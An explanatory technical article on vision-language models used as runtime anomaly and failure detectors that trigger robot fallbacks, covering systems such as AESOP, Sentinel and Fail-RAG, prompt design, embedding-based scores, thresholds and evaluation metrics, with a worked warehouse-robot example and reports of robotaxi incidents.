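# Vision-language models as runtime anomaly detectors that trigger robot fallback behavior

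## The robot policy, the monitor and the fallback

A runtime monitor watches a robot during operation and raises an alarm. The simplest monitors are devices such as a bumper switch that cuts the motors or a laser scanner that stops a machine when anything enters a marked zone. Since 2023, researchers have tried a different kind, in which a large model pretrained on internet data looks for things that make the scene around the robot strange or dangerous. This is often a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and answers in text. After an alarm, a fallback replaces the robot's ordinary behavior, and the robot stops, retreats or lands somewhere else.

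The nominal policy is the controller that does the robot's task when nothing is wrong. Engineers used to write most of it by hand, but increasingly it is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that is built on a VLM and outputs robot actions. In a typical VLA, an encoder turns camera images into vectors, a language model combines these with a written instruction, and a decoder turns the result into motor commands (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Safety*). The policy is a probability distribution π(a | o, l) over the next action a, given the observations so far, o, and the instruction, l. Most VLAs learn this distribution by imitation, in which training raises the probability of the actions that human demonstrators took.

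One widely used collection, Open X-Embodiment, holds about a million such demonstrations from 22 types of robot, but these cover only a small part of what a robot could encounter. The training objective doesn't determine what the policy does in a scene that resembles none of them. Such a scene is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it is unlike the data used to train the policy or to show that it was reliable.

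### One alarm, from camera to person

A hypothetical warehouse robot drives down an aisle at 1.5 m/s, can brake at 1 m/s² and has a camera that delivers ten frames a second. A leaking bottle of bleach lies on the floor ahead. The bottle is borrowed from a warehouse-robot test scenario in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024), where it is on a conveyor belt. The robot travels 15 cm between frames and needs 1.5 s and 1.125 m (v²/2a) to stop. If the puddle is nearer than that when braking starts, the robot rolls into it even if the alarm was accurate.

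Sinha and colleagues built a system called AESOP that has nearly every stage such an alarm can pass through. At each control step, it receives an observation of the surroundings and the robot's state, such as its position and velocity. A fast detector, which uses little computation and runs at every control step or camera frame, computes an anomaly score by comparing the observation with a stored record of ordinary operation. Frames of shelves and pallets score low. The puddle resembles nothing in the record, so its score crosses a threshold and sets off the alarm.

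At this point the system has detected only that the scene is unusual. The slow reasoner, a large model, then determines whether the anomaly matters by writing out an assessment, which takes far longer than one control step. AESOP gives it a description of the scene and a short list of permitted fallbacks. Its final answer is a single number, either zero to carry on or the number of one of the fallbacks.

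The robot keeps moving while the slow reasoner runs. The designers therefore assume an upper bound, K, on the number of control steps the reasoner needs. For those K steps, the robot follows a path from which it can still reach every fallback on the list. This usually makes it slow down. If it didn't, the warehouse robot would travel 1.5 m along the aisle for every second the reasoner took.

If the monitor triggers a fallback, a different control plan takes over and steers the robot into a recovery set, a set of safe states in which a known controller can keep it indefinitely. Formally, let x′ = f(x, u) be the next state after state x and control input u. A set R of safe states qualifies if every x in R has some permitted u for which f(x, u) is also in R. A parked robot with its brakes on meets this condition. Sinha and colleagues gave their test drone an alternative landing spot and a holding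 zone, where hovering meets the condition for as long as the battery lasts. Control engineers call the general arrangement, in which a trusted controller backs up an untrusted one, the Simplex architecture, and it predates language models.

If the answer is zero, the nominal policy continues its task. After a fallback, AESOP has no step for leaving the recovery set, so in practice a person has to release the robot. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, built their system for a small autonomous vessel around this last stage. The system alerts an operator on shore, and a VLM picks one cautious maneuver or holds the vessel in place. The operator can override it with a joystick at any moment, as a draft international code for autonomous ships requires. Christensen and colleagues cite early experiments on inland vessels that suggest operators take more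 than 20 s to take over. The warehouse robot would travel 30 m in 20 s, so its fallback has to work without an operator for at least that long.

### What geometric checks miss

A conventional safety check works on quantities that a robot can measure or estimate, such as distances, speeds and angles. The planner rejects any path that takes the robot's state outside a permitted region. This detects walls, people in the way and the edge of a loading dock, but not the bleach, because a puddle has almost no height, the floor under it is flat, and a path through it causes no collision.

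The same gap is worse for a drone whose landing pad is on fire. The pad is exactly where the map puts it, the vision system can locate it with high confidence, and the flight controller can touch down on it, but no variable in the drone's state represents whether the pad is burning. Situations like this, which are unusual or dangerous because of what things mean and not because of geometry alone, are called semantic anomalies. Christensen and colleagues give the example of a diver-down flag in a harbor, which means that people are in the water in a spot that may look like open sea to a collision-avoidance system.

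A robot can also make the opposite mistake and react to a danger or rule that isn't there. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, describe two such cases from Tesla cars. In one, pictures of stop signs on roadside billboards caused sudden braking. In the other, a car was following a truck that carried disconnected traffic lights. The car's display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the vehicle, and its driver-assistance system disengaged. The researchers rebuilt both situations in a driving simulator with a simple rule-following car, which stopped in unsafe places such as the middle of an intersection or a freeway. A check for collisions with fixed objects would not flag a stop on an empty stretch of freeway.

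Arguably no component failed in either case. The object detector reported a stop sign, and the billboard did show one. Elhafsi and colleagues reserve the term "semantic anomaly" for this narrower class, odd combinations of individually familiar things. Ordinary engineering handles the class poorly. One can train separate classifiers for burning landing pads, stop signs on billboards and bleach, but Sinha and colleagues argue that some failures will always remain outside the list, and that a model with broad general knowledge is the natural thing to try. That is a good reason to try one, but it gives little indication of how many of the remaining failures such a model will detect.

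### Novel, hazardous, failing or broken

The word "anomaly" does duty for at least four different conditions, and each of them can occur alone.

A scene can be novel but harmless. Sinha and colleagues give the example of an air taxi that encounters a plane on a known flight path. The record of earlier flights contains no such encounter, but the air taxi has no reason to land.

A hazardous scene can be entirely familiar. For example, a forklift that crosses a warehouse robot's aisle forty times a day could crush the robot or a person, but the training data include many forklifts and the policy yields correctly every time.

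A policy can fail at its task in a familiar, safe scene even when all its components are working. Elhafsi and colleagues tested a learned policy that moved a simulated robot arm to put blocks into bowls, one of its training tasks. With nothing unusual on the table, it still failed about 30% of the time, and in some of the failures the arm kept reaching for empty patches of the workspace. A monitor that examined only the scene would have had no anomaly to detect.

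A component can also break while everything else goes well. Christensen and colleagues list the loss of a sensor among the technical, foreseeable faults of an autonomous ship. For example, a vessel could lose one camera on a calm day in its home harbor and still hold its course with the remaining sensors.

The leaking bleach is both novel and hazardous, yet the policy may be performing its task correctly and on schedule as it moves the robot toward the puddle. What a monitor can catch depends on which of the four it measures. AESOP tests for novelty first and hazard second, which saves a lot of computing, but a hazard similar enough to the stored record never reaches the slow reasoner.

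Elhafsi and colleagues tested two detection methods, and neither could have replaced the other. Their language-model monitor caught 92% of the semantic anomalies in simulated driving but only 9% of the object detector's own errors. A conventional method that estimates the detector's uncertainty caught 30% of the semantic anomalies and 80% of the errors. The conventional method raised far fewer false alarms in the semantic anomaly tests. In the tests on the detector's errors, both methods raised false alarms in more than 40% of the cases where the detector had been right.

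### Counting misses and false alarms

Two rates describe most of what a monitor gets wrong. The miss rate is the share of real hazards or failures for which no alarm is raised. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless frames or episodes on which one is raised, and it means little until one knows whether the count was by frame or by episode. Balanced accuracy combines the two:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [(1 − miss rate) + (1 − false-alarm rate)]

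Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is very misleading when hazards are rare. The driving test of Elhafsi and colleagues contained 50 semantic anomalies and 1,585 ordinary observations. Their monitor missed 8% of the anomalies and raised false alarms on 22% of the ordinary observations, for a balanced accuracy of 85% and a plain accuracy of about 78%. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have a plain accuracy of 97% on this test, but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as random guessing.

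Even the 85% needs careful interpretation, because the researchers counted an anomaly as caught if the monitor raised an alarm at any time while the anomaly was in view, but counted false alarms for each observation. At two observations a second, a 22% false alarm rate means a false alarm every two or three seconds on average. Balanced accuracy also gives misses and false alarms equal weight, and there is no particular reason why the same weighting should suit both a drone over a burning pad and a robot in a warehouse aisle.

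### From novelty detection to language models

The idea of a robot that switches to cautious behavior in unfamiliar surroundings predates large language models. *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) described an influential version. The robot steered using a neural network that processed camera images, while a second network, an autoencoder, checked whether the images were familiar. An autoencoder compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs images like those it trained on well and others badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests novelty. The robot could drive 50% faster than a safe baseline policy in familiar types of environment, and it reverted to the safe behavior in novel ones while collecting new training data.

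Such a detector responds to how an image looks, so it can treat a billboard by a road as normal whatever is printed on it. In 2023 Elhafsi and colleagues turned to a language model, which could reason about how the objects in a scene relate to each other and needed neither the policy's training data nor examples of its failures. However, the model was too slow to run at every control step and was not connected to a fallback. AESOP addressed both problems in 2024, but its fallbacks did not avoid regions that were dangerous because of what they contained, so a drone escaping one fire could in principle fly through another. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) addressed this with a system called FORTRESS, in which a drone looks for a rooftop to land on and plans a path that avoids hazards such as heat and construction work. Christensen and colleagues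 applied the approach on the water the same year.

### Robots in use in 2026

Most working robots don't yet need a vision-language model to monitor them and trigger a fallback. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million, mostly machines that repeat a single job, such as painting cars. More versatile robots remain unreliable. The paper gives the example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day, which results in 100 mistakes a day.

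Robotaxis encounter unforeseen situations on public roads every day. Waymo, which has published the most detail, uses a VLM in its driving system. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives an example similar to the burning landing pad. A vehicle is on fire ahead, the lane beside it is physically clear, and the VLM sends a signal that prompts the car to take another route or turn around. The VLM advises the nominal policy here but does not take control from it. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), VLMs are too slow for real-time control and weak at judging space. A separate onboard system checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that fail.

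When that is not enough, the car stops or asks a person. As of February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles. They advise the cars but do not drive them. According to Waymo, advice arrives within seconds, the car can reject it, and most of the time the car resolves its question by itself (Shepardson, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, Reuters). Aurora's driverless trucks work in a similar way, according to a company letter published by the Office of Senator Markey. The truck sends a trigger, for instance at an unusual road closure, and a specialist supplies context. A stopped Waymo may drive on unaided, or the company may send roadside staff to collect it (Waymo, 2024).

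Stopping is a weaker fallback than it sounds. One parked car is in a recovery set, but a few dozen stopped at intersections without working traffic lights cause a traffic jam. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Fortune (2025) described Waymo cars that halted with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended the service.

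*Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes two recalls in November 2026 for the opposite failure, in which a car drives on when the scene calls for something else. In unusual circumstances, Waymo's cars could enter a closed freeway lane and keep going. Nobody was hurt in those incidents. A closed lane can be as flat and empty as an open one, and outsiders cannot tell whether the onboard systems missed the closure or recognized it and the car drove on anyway. The other recall followed a collision in which a car had been obeying a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished the update for that problem on November 6. When it announced the closed-lane recall, it was still working on a remedy and had already taken its cars off freeways throughout the United States.

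## What the vision-language model is shown and asked

Designers choose how to present the scene to the model, such as a written list of objects, a single image or a video, and what question to ask about it. Either choice can change whether the monitor flags the same scene. A monitor cannot flag a closed lane or a puddle of bleach if that detail is lost before it reaches the model.

### A list of objects in words

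The 2023 anomaly detector of Elhafsi and colleagues gave its language model text descriptions of scenes rather than images. Twice a second, an open-vocabulary object detector, which searches an image for any phrases a programmer supplies, examined the view from a simulated car. The phrases paired objects with places, such as "near the road" or "on the bridge". The phrases that matched formed a scene description, which the system inserted into a fixed prompt for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model of the time.

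The prompt contained one worked example, a street with a cyclist, a car and a pedestrian carrying a bright green balloon. For each object, the example went through four questions: whether it is common to see while driving, whether it can influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it can cause unsafe maneuvers. The balloon counted as an anomaly because the car might mistake it for a green light. The model then wrote the same analysis for the new scene and ended with a single verdict of normal or anomalous.

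Text can describe how objects relate, which makes a "truck carrying a traffic light" easy to tell from a traffic light. The monitor caught all 15 strange objects in an adjacent lane (an elephant and a boat, for example), 15 of 16 stop signs on billboards and 16 of 19 traffic lights on trucks, but it also raised false alarms on 46% of the observations in ordinary drives past traffic lights. Many of the errors came from the object detector, which sometimes reported things "on a billboard" when there was no billboard. With correct descriptions from the simulator instead, the monitor caught all 50 anomalies and its overall false-alarm rate fell from 22% to 8%, so nearly two thirds of the false alarms came from turning the image into words.

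Even a reasonable description can mislead the model. It took "house on the sidewalk" to mean a building that obstructed the road. In the tests with blocks and bowls, it dismissed a light brown fedora beside an orange bowl because the color names differed, although the two looked alike. In two driving scenes that the model had misjudged, listing the same objects in a different order reversed its verdict.

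The block tests also showed that the model can judge a scene sensibly and still fail to predict whether the policy will succeed. The model flagged 86% of the objects that the researchers had chosen to resemble a block or bowl and only 16% of those chosen not to, which is close to what a person would do. But in the episodes with a look-alike object, it raised an alarm in 83% of the runs that failed and 90% of the runs that succeeded, so its alarms were useless for predicting failure.

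### A single image or a video

An image keeps the colors and shapes that a list of words loses, but it shows only one moment. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, measured what this costs. Their monitor, Sentinel, watches a learned policy carry out a task and flags runs that are failing. Its prompt has three parts:

- The first tells the model that it is the runtime monitor of a robot and must analyze a video, at about one frame per second.
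- The second describes the task in detail and gives the elapsed time and the time limit.
- The third sets out the answer. The model writes its own questions about how the robot and the objects moved, answers them, assesses progress against the time left, and concludes with "ok" or "failure".

Agia and colleagues found that the model described the video more accurately when it wrote these questions itself than when they supplied them.

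In one simulated task, two robot arms had to close a box with three lids. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, raised false alarms on 9% of the successful runs when given the video. Given only the latest image and nearly the same prompt, it raised false alarms on all of them. In a typical case, the robots had closed the box, so no separate lids were visible, and the model inferred that the lids weren't folded yet. Without the earlier frames, it could not distinguish a closed box from an untouched one, and it reported a failure because the prompt gave the elapsed time as 30 out of 30 seconds. More detailed questions about the lids barely helped.

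Video makes less difference when the result is easy to see. In a second task, the arms had to cover a box with a blanket. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised false alarms on 18% of successful runs with one image and 16% with video. GPT-4o, the better model on the first task, raised them on more than 90% with either input.

### Sentinel's second detector

Sentinel also checks the policy's actions, because a video at one frame per second is a poor way to catch a jittering arm. It was built for diffusion policies, which turn random noise into a sequence of actions over many small steps. In the box task, the policy predicts 16 actions, carries out the first four and then predicts 16 more, so that two successive predictions overlap by 12 steps. If the policy is working well, the two should roughly agree about those steps. The check, called STAC, draws a batch of predictions each time, measures the statistical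 distance D between the old and new distributions over the overlap, and adds up the distances:

η = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dⱼ

It raises an alarm when η exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs. Comparing whole distributions matters because a policy may have two good plans, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, so two single samples could differ even when the policy is working well.

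Sentinel raises an alarm if either detector does. Each cell in the table gives the share of failed runs that the detector flagged, then the share of successful runs on which it raised a false alarm.

| Detector | Closing a box, mostly erratic failures | Covering a box, mostly steady failures | Pushing a chair, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 99% / 6% | 12% / 7% | 80% / 10% |
| VLM with video | 77% / 9% | 85% / 7% | 90% / 0% |
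| Sentinel | 100% / 13% | 88% / 11% | 100% / 10% |

In the blanket task, the policy tended to let go of the blanket too early, but it did so smoothly and consistently, so STAC had almost nothing to detect. The chair results are encouraging but come from only 20 runs.

The VLM was slow in every task. A box-closing run lasted at most 24 s, and the VLM's alarms in failed runs came after about 21 s on average. In the chair task, they came after 12.9 s, compared with 9.8 s for STAC. Agia and colleagues computed these times from recordings, so the times exclude GPT-4o's response time, which averaged another 14 s per query. They accept the delay because they use the VLM only for failures that don't need an immediate response, such as a stalled arm, but the bleach on the warehouse floor needs a faster one.

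### More frames, more cameras and marks on the image

Longer videos don't reliably improve accuracy. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three small open models could label situations as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, given between 2 and 32 frames from robots driving among people and obstacles. Always answering "safe" would have been 71.6% accurate. With 32 frames instead of 2, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL rose from 72.0% to 73.2%, while that of InternVL fell from 66.1% to 54.2%.

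No configuration labeled more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames as unsafe, although a robot could still have reacted if the model labeled such a frame "potentially unsafe". The test was hard for a VLM because the correct labels depended mostly on distances, such as an obstacle within 0.35 m, and the researchers kept these thresholds out of the prompt. A laser scanner measures such distances directly. With the longest history, adding the robot's motion and laser readings to the prompt as text raised the share of potentially unsafe frames that Qwen recognized from 31% to 50%.

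Extra cameras can reveal what one view hides if the model compares the views. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tests 13 models on recordings of finished manipulation attempts and describes one in which a robot tried to put grapes in a box. The grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera, but two other views showed them still on the table. A model given all three views answered that the attempt had succeeded.

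Cropping can make a small detail easier to see. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash choose the region that would show whether the attempt had worked, then judge the cropped video. Its balanced accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.7%. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. It suits questions such as whether a peg is in a hole, but is riskier for a safety monitor because the hazard may lie outside the region that matters to the task.

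A designer can also add lines or marks to the image. Christensen and colleagues draw candidate paths on their vessel's camera image, and the model picks one. In the warehouse aisle, a line on the floor would show the robot's exact planned path, which is hard to describe in words, and the model could then judge whether the line crosses the puddle. But the line covers part of the image, and it misleads the model if the software projects it in the wrong place. With numbered marks, the model also can't easily point to a hazard that nobody marked.

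### How the question is put

A yes-or-no question gives the controller something simple to act on, but its wording sets the default answer in doubtful cases. Sentinel's prompt instructed the model not to declare a failure unless the robot was unlikely to finish in time. By contrast, Elhafsi and colleagues' block-and-bowl prompt instructed the model to flag anything with any similarity to a block or bowl "just in case", which probably explains many of the model's alarms on successful runs.

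Models also have their own biases. Navasardyan and colleagues read the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B, an open model, and found that it often included the crucial doubt, but the model answered "success" anyway. In one case, the reasoning raised but did not resolve the question of whether a toy was in a drawer or just at the drawer, and the model still passed the attempt.

A rating would let engineers choose their own alarm threshold, as they do with a fast detector, but only if the rating is reliable. Farooq and colleagues tested whether each model's labels were more often correct when the model gave them a higher probability. For Qwen they were, with a correlation of about 0.3. For InternVL with 26 or more frames and no sensor text, the correlation was about −0.5, so its more confident answers were wrong more often. A threshold that works for one model may therefore favor wrong answers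 from another.

Another option is to have the model choose from a list, such as AESOP's numbered fallbacks. In *Fail-RAG*, Salvi and Hu (2026) had a model label each part of a warehouse operation, such as the arm or the pallet, as normal, anomalous or unknown. They report that restricting the answers this way improved accuracy significantly. An "unknown" label is also useful, since the robot can slow down while it collects more images.

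Whether the model gives its reasoning before or after its verdict could also matter. A language model writes one word after another, so its reasoning can affect the verdict only if it comes first. Elhafsi and colleagues and Agia and colleagues put the reasoning first, while Salvi and Hu list the reason as the last field of their answer template. None of them compared the two orders. Putting the reasoning first does not eliminate errors. In *FailBench*, Gemma's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its correct ones, averaging 1,868 characters against 1,464. This doesn't show that the extra reasoning did harm, since harder cases may prompt more of it.

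### A prompt for the warehouse robot

A prompt for the robot that is approaching the bleach might read:

> You are the safety monitor of a warehouse robot that carries boxes along an aisle. The video shows the last four seconds from its front camera, at two frames per second. The robot is moving forward at 1.5 m/s. List everything on the floor ahead. For each item, describe what would happen if the robot drove over it. Finish with one word, CONTINUE or STOP. Answer STOP only if the robot is clearly in danger.

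Suppose the video shows a shiny patch on the floor and a bottle on its side. The model might correctly write that the patch could be a spilled liquid and still answer CONTINUE, because it isn't certain and a thin puddle won't obviously damage a robot. If the prompt's last sentence were "Answer STOP unless the floor ahead is clearly safe", the same observations would favor STOP, but the robot would also stop for many harmless reflections. Changing "the robot" to "the robot or anyone nearby" could also change the answer, since wheels that roll through bleach spread it down the aisle. Engineers therefore need to test the exact wording they intend to use on both harmless and hazardous scenes, and test again after changing the model.

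### Examples and past failures

The sample prompt describes what the robot does but gives no examples of normal or dangerous floors. Elhafsi and colleagues found that examples made the language model's answers more relevant and reliable. However, the model often copied the reasoning in their worked driving example and focused too little on the new scene. It drew on broader knowledge when it had no examples.

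In Sentinel's blanket task, one kind of example in the prompt reduced missed failures and another reduced false alarms. With the basic video prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 79% of failures and raised false alarms on 16% of successful runs. Adding a video of a successful run raised these figures to 94% and 23%. Adding images of the finished task instead lowered them to 76% and 7%. A majority vote among the three prompts caught 85% of failures with 7% false alarms, but used three times as many queries.

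Fail-RAG gives the VLM examples of failure. It combines several video frames into one image and uses CLIP, a model that turns images and text into comparable vectors, to find the most similar cases in a database of labeled incidents. The VLM, a Qwen2.5-VL model with 32 billion parameters, receives those cases along with the new image. Salvi and Hu tested the method on five operations, including stacking boxes on a pallet and carrying goods on a mobile robot. It was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average than the same VLM alone, and was less accurate in only one configuration, with the mobile carrier.

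The gain is large, but the test favored retrieval. For each failure scenario and frame rate, the database held five images and the researchers tested on three others. Fail-RAG therefore had to recognize repeats of known incidents, and it generally did better when the scenarios in the database looked less alike. A warehouse with a record of past spills could benefit a lot, but if the database contains only toppled boxes, the closest match to a puddle may be irrelevant or misleading.

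### Detectors trained on failures

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on labeled examples of failure. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026) argues for fine-tuning on the grounds that VLMs perform poorly without it and that converting images to text loses fine visual cues. It also criticizes earlier fine-tuned detectors for assuming a fixed list of failure types, and its own model is trained to explain failures in open-ended language.

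The gains from fine-tuning have not transferred well to other datasets so far. Navasardyan and colleagues compared five fine-tuned failure detectors with the general models they were built from, and all five scored lower. Two of the differences were negligible, and the largest was almost nine points of balanced accuracy. One detector, Guardian, nearly matched its original model, at 62.7% against 62.9%, but only because the test included two datasets from Guardian's developers. On the other eleven datasets, it scored 59.6% against 63.9%.

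Another detector, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%. About 80% of the attempts in that test were failures, so a detector that always answered "failure" would have scored nearly as well. On a balanced sample from the same source, RoboFAC-7B labeled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

Fine-tuning can still help when the test data resemble the training data. On one of its developers' datasets, Guardian scored 85%, while Gemini 3 Flash, the best model overall, scored 79%. That advantage could be useful for an arm that repeats one job in front of one camera. All the recordings in *FailBench* show arms working at tables, so the comparison may differ for robots that drive or fly.

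## Fast anomaly scores that run on every frame

Even a well-prompted VLM is too slow to examine every frame from the warehouse robot's camera. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) sped up a 7-billion-parameter model to about 500 ms per answer. In that time, the robot receives five frames and travels 75 cm. A fast detector saves time by comparing vectors instead of writing an answer.

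### From a scene to a vector

An embedding model takes a text or an image and returns a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training gives inputs with similar meanings nearby vectors, so the vector for "a pallet in the aisle" should be closer to the one for "a crate in the aisle" than to the one for "a landing pad on fire". An embedding model runs once per scene, while a chat model computes similar vectors internally but has to repeat the computation for every word it writes.

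Like the 2023 monitor of Elhafsi and colleagues, AESOP puts a list of detected objects into a prompt. The embedding model then turns the whole prompt, including its description of the robot and the task, into one vector. Sinha and colleagues found this context necessary because the vector for an object label alone doesn't capture how the object relates to the robot or the things around it. In their drone tests, a drone on the landing box set off the alarm even though the record of ordinary flights included other drones on the ground.

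### The score and its threshold

Before deployment, engineers embed N ordinary scenes and store the vectors e₁ to e_N. AESOP's simplest score for a new scene with vector e is

s(e) = −maxᵢ [ (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖) ]

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The score is the negative of the highest similarity to any stored scene, so a familiar scene scores close to −1 and a novel one scores higher.

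The software computes the threshold τ from the stored scenes. It scores each scene against only the others, because a scene compared with itself would always score exactly −1. It then sets τ to the smallest value that is at least as high as a chosen share α of these scores.

Suppose the warehouse robot has three stored scenes, with vectors of only two numbers:

| Stored scene | Vector | Most similar other scene | Score with itself left out |
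|---|---|---|---|
| Empty aisle | (1, 0) | Pallets | −0.80 |
| Pallets | (0.8, 0.6) | Forklift | −0.96 |
| Forklift | (0.6, 0.8) | Pallets | −0.96 |

With α = 0.95, all three scores must be at or below the threshold, so τ = −0.80. A new frame with the vector (0.96, 0.28) has a similarity of 0.96 to the empty aisle, so it scores −0.96 and raises no alarm. If the bleach puddle has the vector (0.28, −0.96), its best match is also the empty aisle, at a similarity of only 0.28, so it scores −0.28 and sets off the alarm. With α = 0.6, only two of the three scores would have to be at or below the threshold, so τ would fall to −0.96 and a frame that scored −0.90 would also set off the alarm.

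With a large store and α = 0.95, about 5% of ordinary frames score above the threshold. At ten frames a second, that is one false alarm every two seconds on average, though the alarms would tend to come in bursts because neighboring frames look alike. AESOP can tolerate some false alarms because an alarm only starts the slow reasoner, but the robot usually slows down while it waits.

One remedy is to set the threshold by run instead of by frame. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) proves a bound on false alarms for STAC, the action check in Sentinel. If new successful runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs, the chance of any false alarm during a successful run is at most a chosen δ. The proof uses conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds from past scores. The proof does not bound the miss rate, which would also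 require data from failed runs.

### Tests on written scenes

Sinha and colleagues first tested the anomaly detector on written lists of objects, so that camera and object detector errors couldn't affect the results. They wrote 1,551 scenes for a warehouse robot at a conveyor belt, 840 for a self-driving taxi and 18,400 for an air taxi. The anomalies included two forklifts in collision, a blank speed limit sign and a rooftop on fire.

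The variety of the stored scenes mattered more than their number. As the researchers added randomly chosen scenes, accuracy rose quickly and then leveled off, because later scenes mostly repeated familiar objects. Accuracy rose steadily with the share of normal concepts (objects or combinations such as "icy helipad") that the stored scenes covered. The air taxi needed the widest coverage. Its normal scenes included a flying bird, and its anomalies included a swarming flock of birds. These are easy to confuse unless the stored scenes also include other flying things, such as blimps.

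Small models did well on these short lists. MPNet, an embedding model with 110 million parameters, reached 93% accuracy in the air taxi domain, and Mistral, with about 7 billion, reached 94%. MPNet often beat BERT-large, which is three times its size, so how a model was trained mattered more than its size. GPT-4 classified 75% of the air taxi scenes correctly when it answered directly and 86% when it reasoned first. However, the embedding detectors had a nearly complete record of normal concepts and GPT-4 had none, so their higher accuracy mostly shows how useful the record is.

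With full coverage, the choice of scoring formula made little difference for three of the four models compared, changing results by no more than about five percentage points. Most of the tests used the five most similar stored scenes instead of one. Another option was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector is from the average stored vector, scaled by how much the stored vectors vary. With few stored scenes, the single closest match and the Mahalanobis distance did poorly for most models.

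### The driving comparison

The next test reused Elhafsi and colleagues' billboard and truck scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. GPT-4V was the version of GPT-4 that accepted images. CLIP turned each camera image directly into a vector. SCOD and the Mahalanobis detector were conventional methods based on the car's own object detector.

| Detector | Input | Anomalies caught | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
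|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Detected objects as text | 74% | 19% | 0.78 |
| GPT-3 with reasoning | Detected objects as text | 89% | 26% | 0.82 |
| MPNet | Corrected objects as text | 69% | 5% | 0.82 |
| Mistral | Corrected objects as text | 95% | 5% | 0.95 |
| SCOD | Image | 40% | 6% | 0.67 |
| Mahalanobis | Image | 40% | 13% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4V | Image | 97% | 27% | 0.85 |
| GPT-4V with reasoning | Image | 89% | 10% | 0.90 |
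| CLIP | Image | 86% | 5% | 0.90 |
| Mistral, store from other routes | Corrected objects as text | 96% | 19% | 0.89 |
| CLIP, store from other routes | Image | 99% | 57% | 0.71 |

Mistral's accuracy of 0.95 depends on perfect object detection, which Sinha and colleagues simulated by removing false detections from the embedding models' object lists and adding missed anomalies. With the detector's uncorrected output, Mistral's accuracy was only 0.70. CLIP reached 0.90 without any such correction. Sinha and colleagues argue that a mature robot would have a better detector, and that the simulator's artificial images were unusually hard for the detector they used. That is plausible, but Mistral's 0.95 is best read as an upper limit.

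MPNet also fell well behind Mistral on the driving images, after nearly matching it on the written scenes, which listed at most three objects. MPNet's accuracy generally dropped as the number of objects in the driving images rose, while Mistral's held steady. A small model may therefore be enough for scenes with few objects, such as a conveyor belt, but not for a busy street.

The last two rows show results on unfamiliar roads. In the main test, the car had already driven every route without the anomalies, so the store contained the same streets and buildings, and often only the billboard or truck was new. The researchers then removed all the routes on which anomalies appeared and built the store from the others. CLIP still caught 99% of the anomalies, but its false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 57%. CLIP's vectors represent how an image looks as well as what it contains, so an ordinary street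 with different buildings was far from everything in the store.

A written list leaves out most of this visual detail, since a stop sign has the same name on any street. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the text detectors do not suffer such drops, but in their own results Mistral's false-alarm rate nearly quadrupled and MPNet's balanced accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.72. New routes probably also bring new combinations of objects.

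### Comparing parts of an image

A single vector for the whole image can hide a small anomaly and doesn't show where it is. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides each image into 256 patches and uses the vision model DINOv2 to compare them with patches from ordinary drives. A second version averages the patches that belong to the same object, such as a truck.

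Ronecker and colleagues also changed how the threshold is set, leaving out a frame's entire drive instead of only the frame. Each video frame has near-copies just before and after it, so a frame left out alone still scores close to −1. The threshold then ends up so low that almost any new drive sets off the alarm. The warehouse robot would need the same precaution.

Results on the CARLA data were much weaker than AESOP's. After a filter removed small isolated detections, the object version caught 44% of the anomalies with a 17% false-alarm rate. The patch version caught 36% with a 36% false-alarm rate, which is no better than chance. GPT-4o caught 33% with a 3% false-alarm rate. The test included strange objects on the road as well as odd combinations, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

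The errors suggest that the detector responded mainly to unfamiliar appearance. The patch version caught 57% of the strange objects but only 4% of the stop signs on billboards, since stop signs and billboards both appeared in ordinary drives. In one image of a Tesla Cybertruck carrying a traffic light, it flagged only the truck, a model missing from the store. Different anomalies also scored in different ranges, so no single threshold worked well for all.

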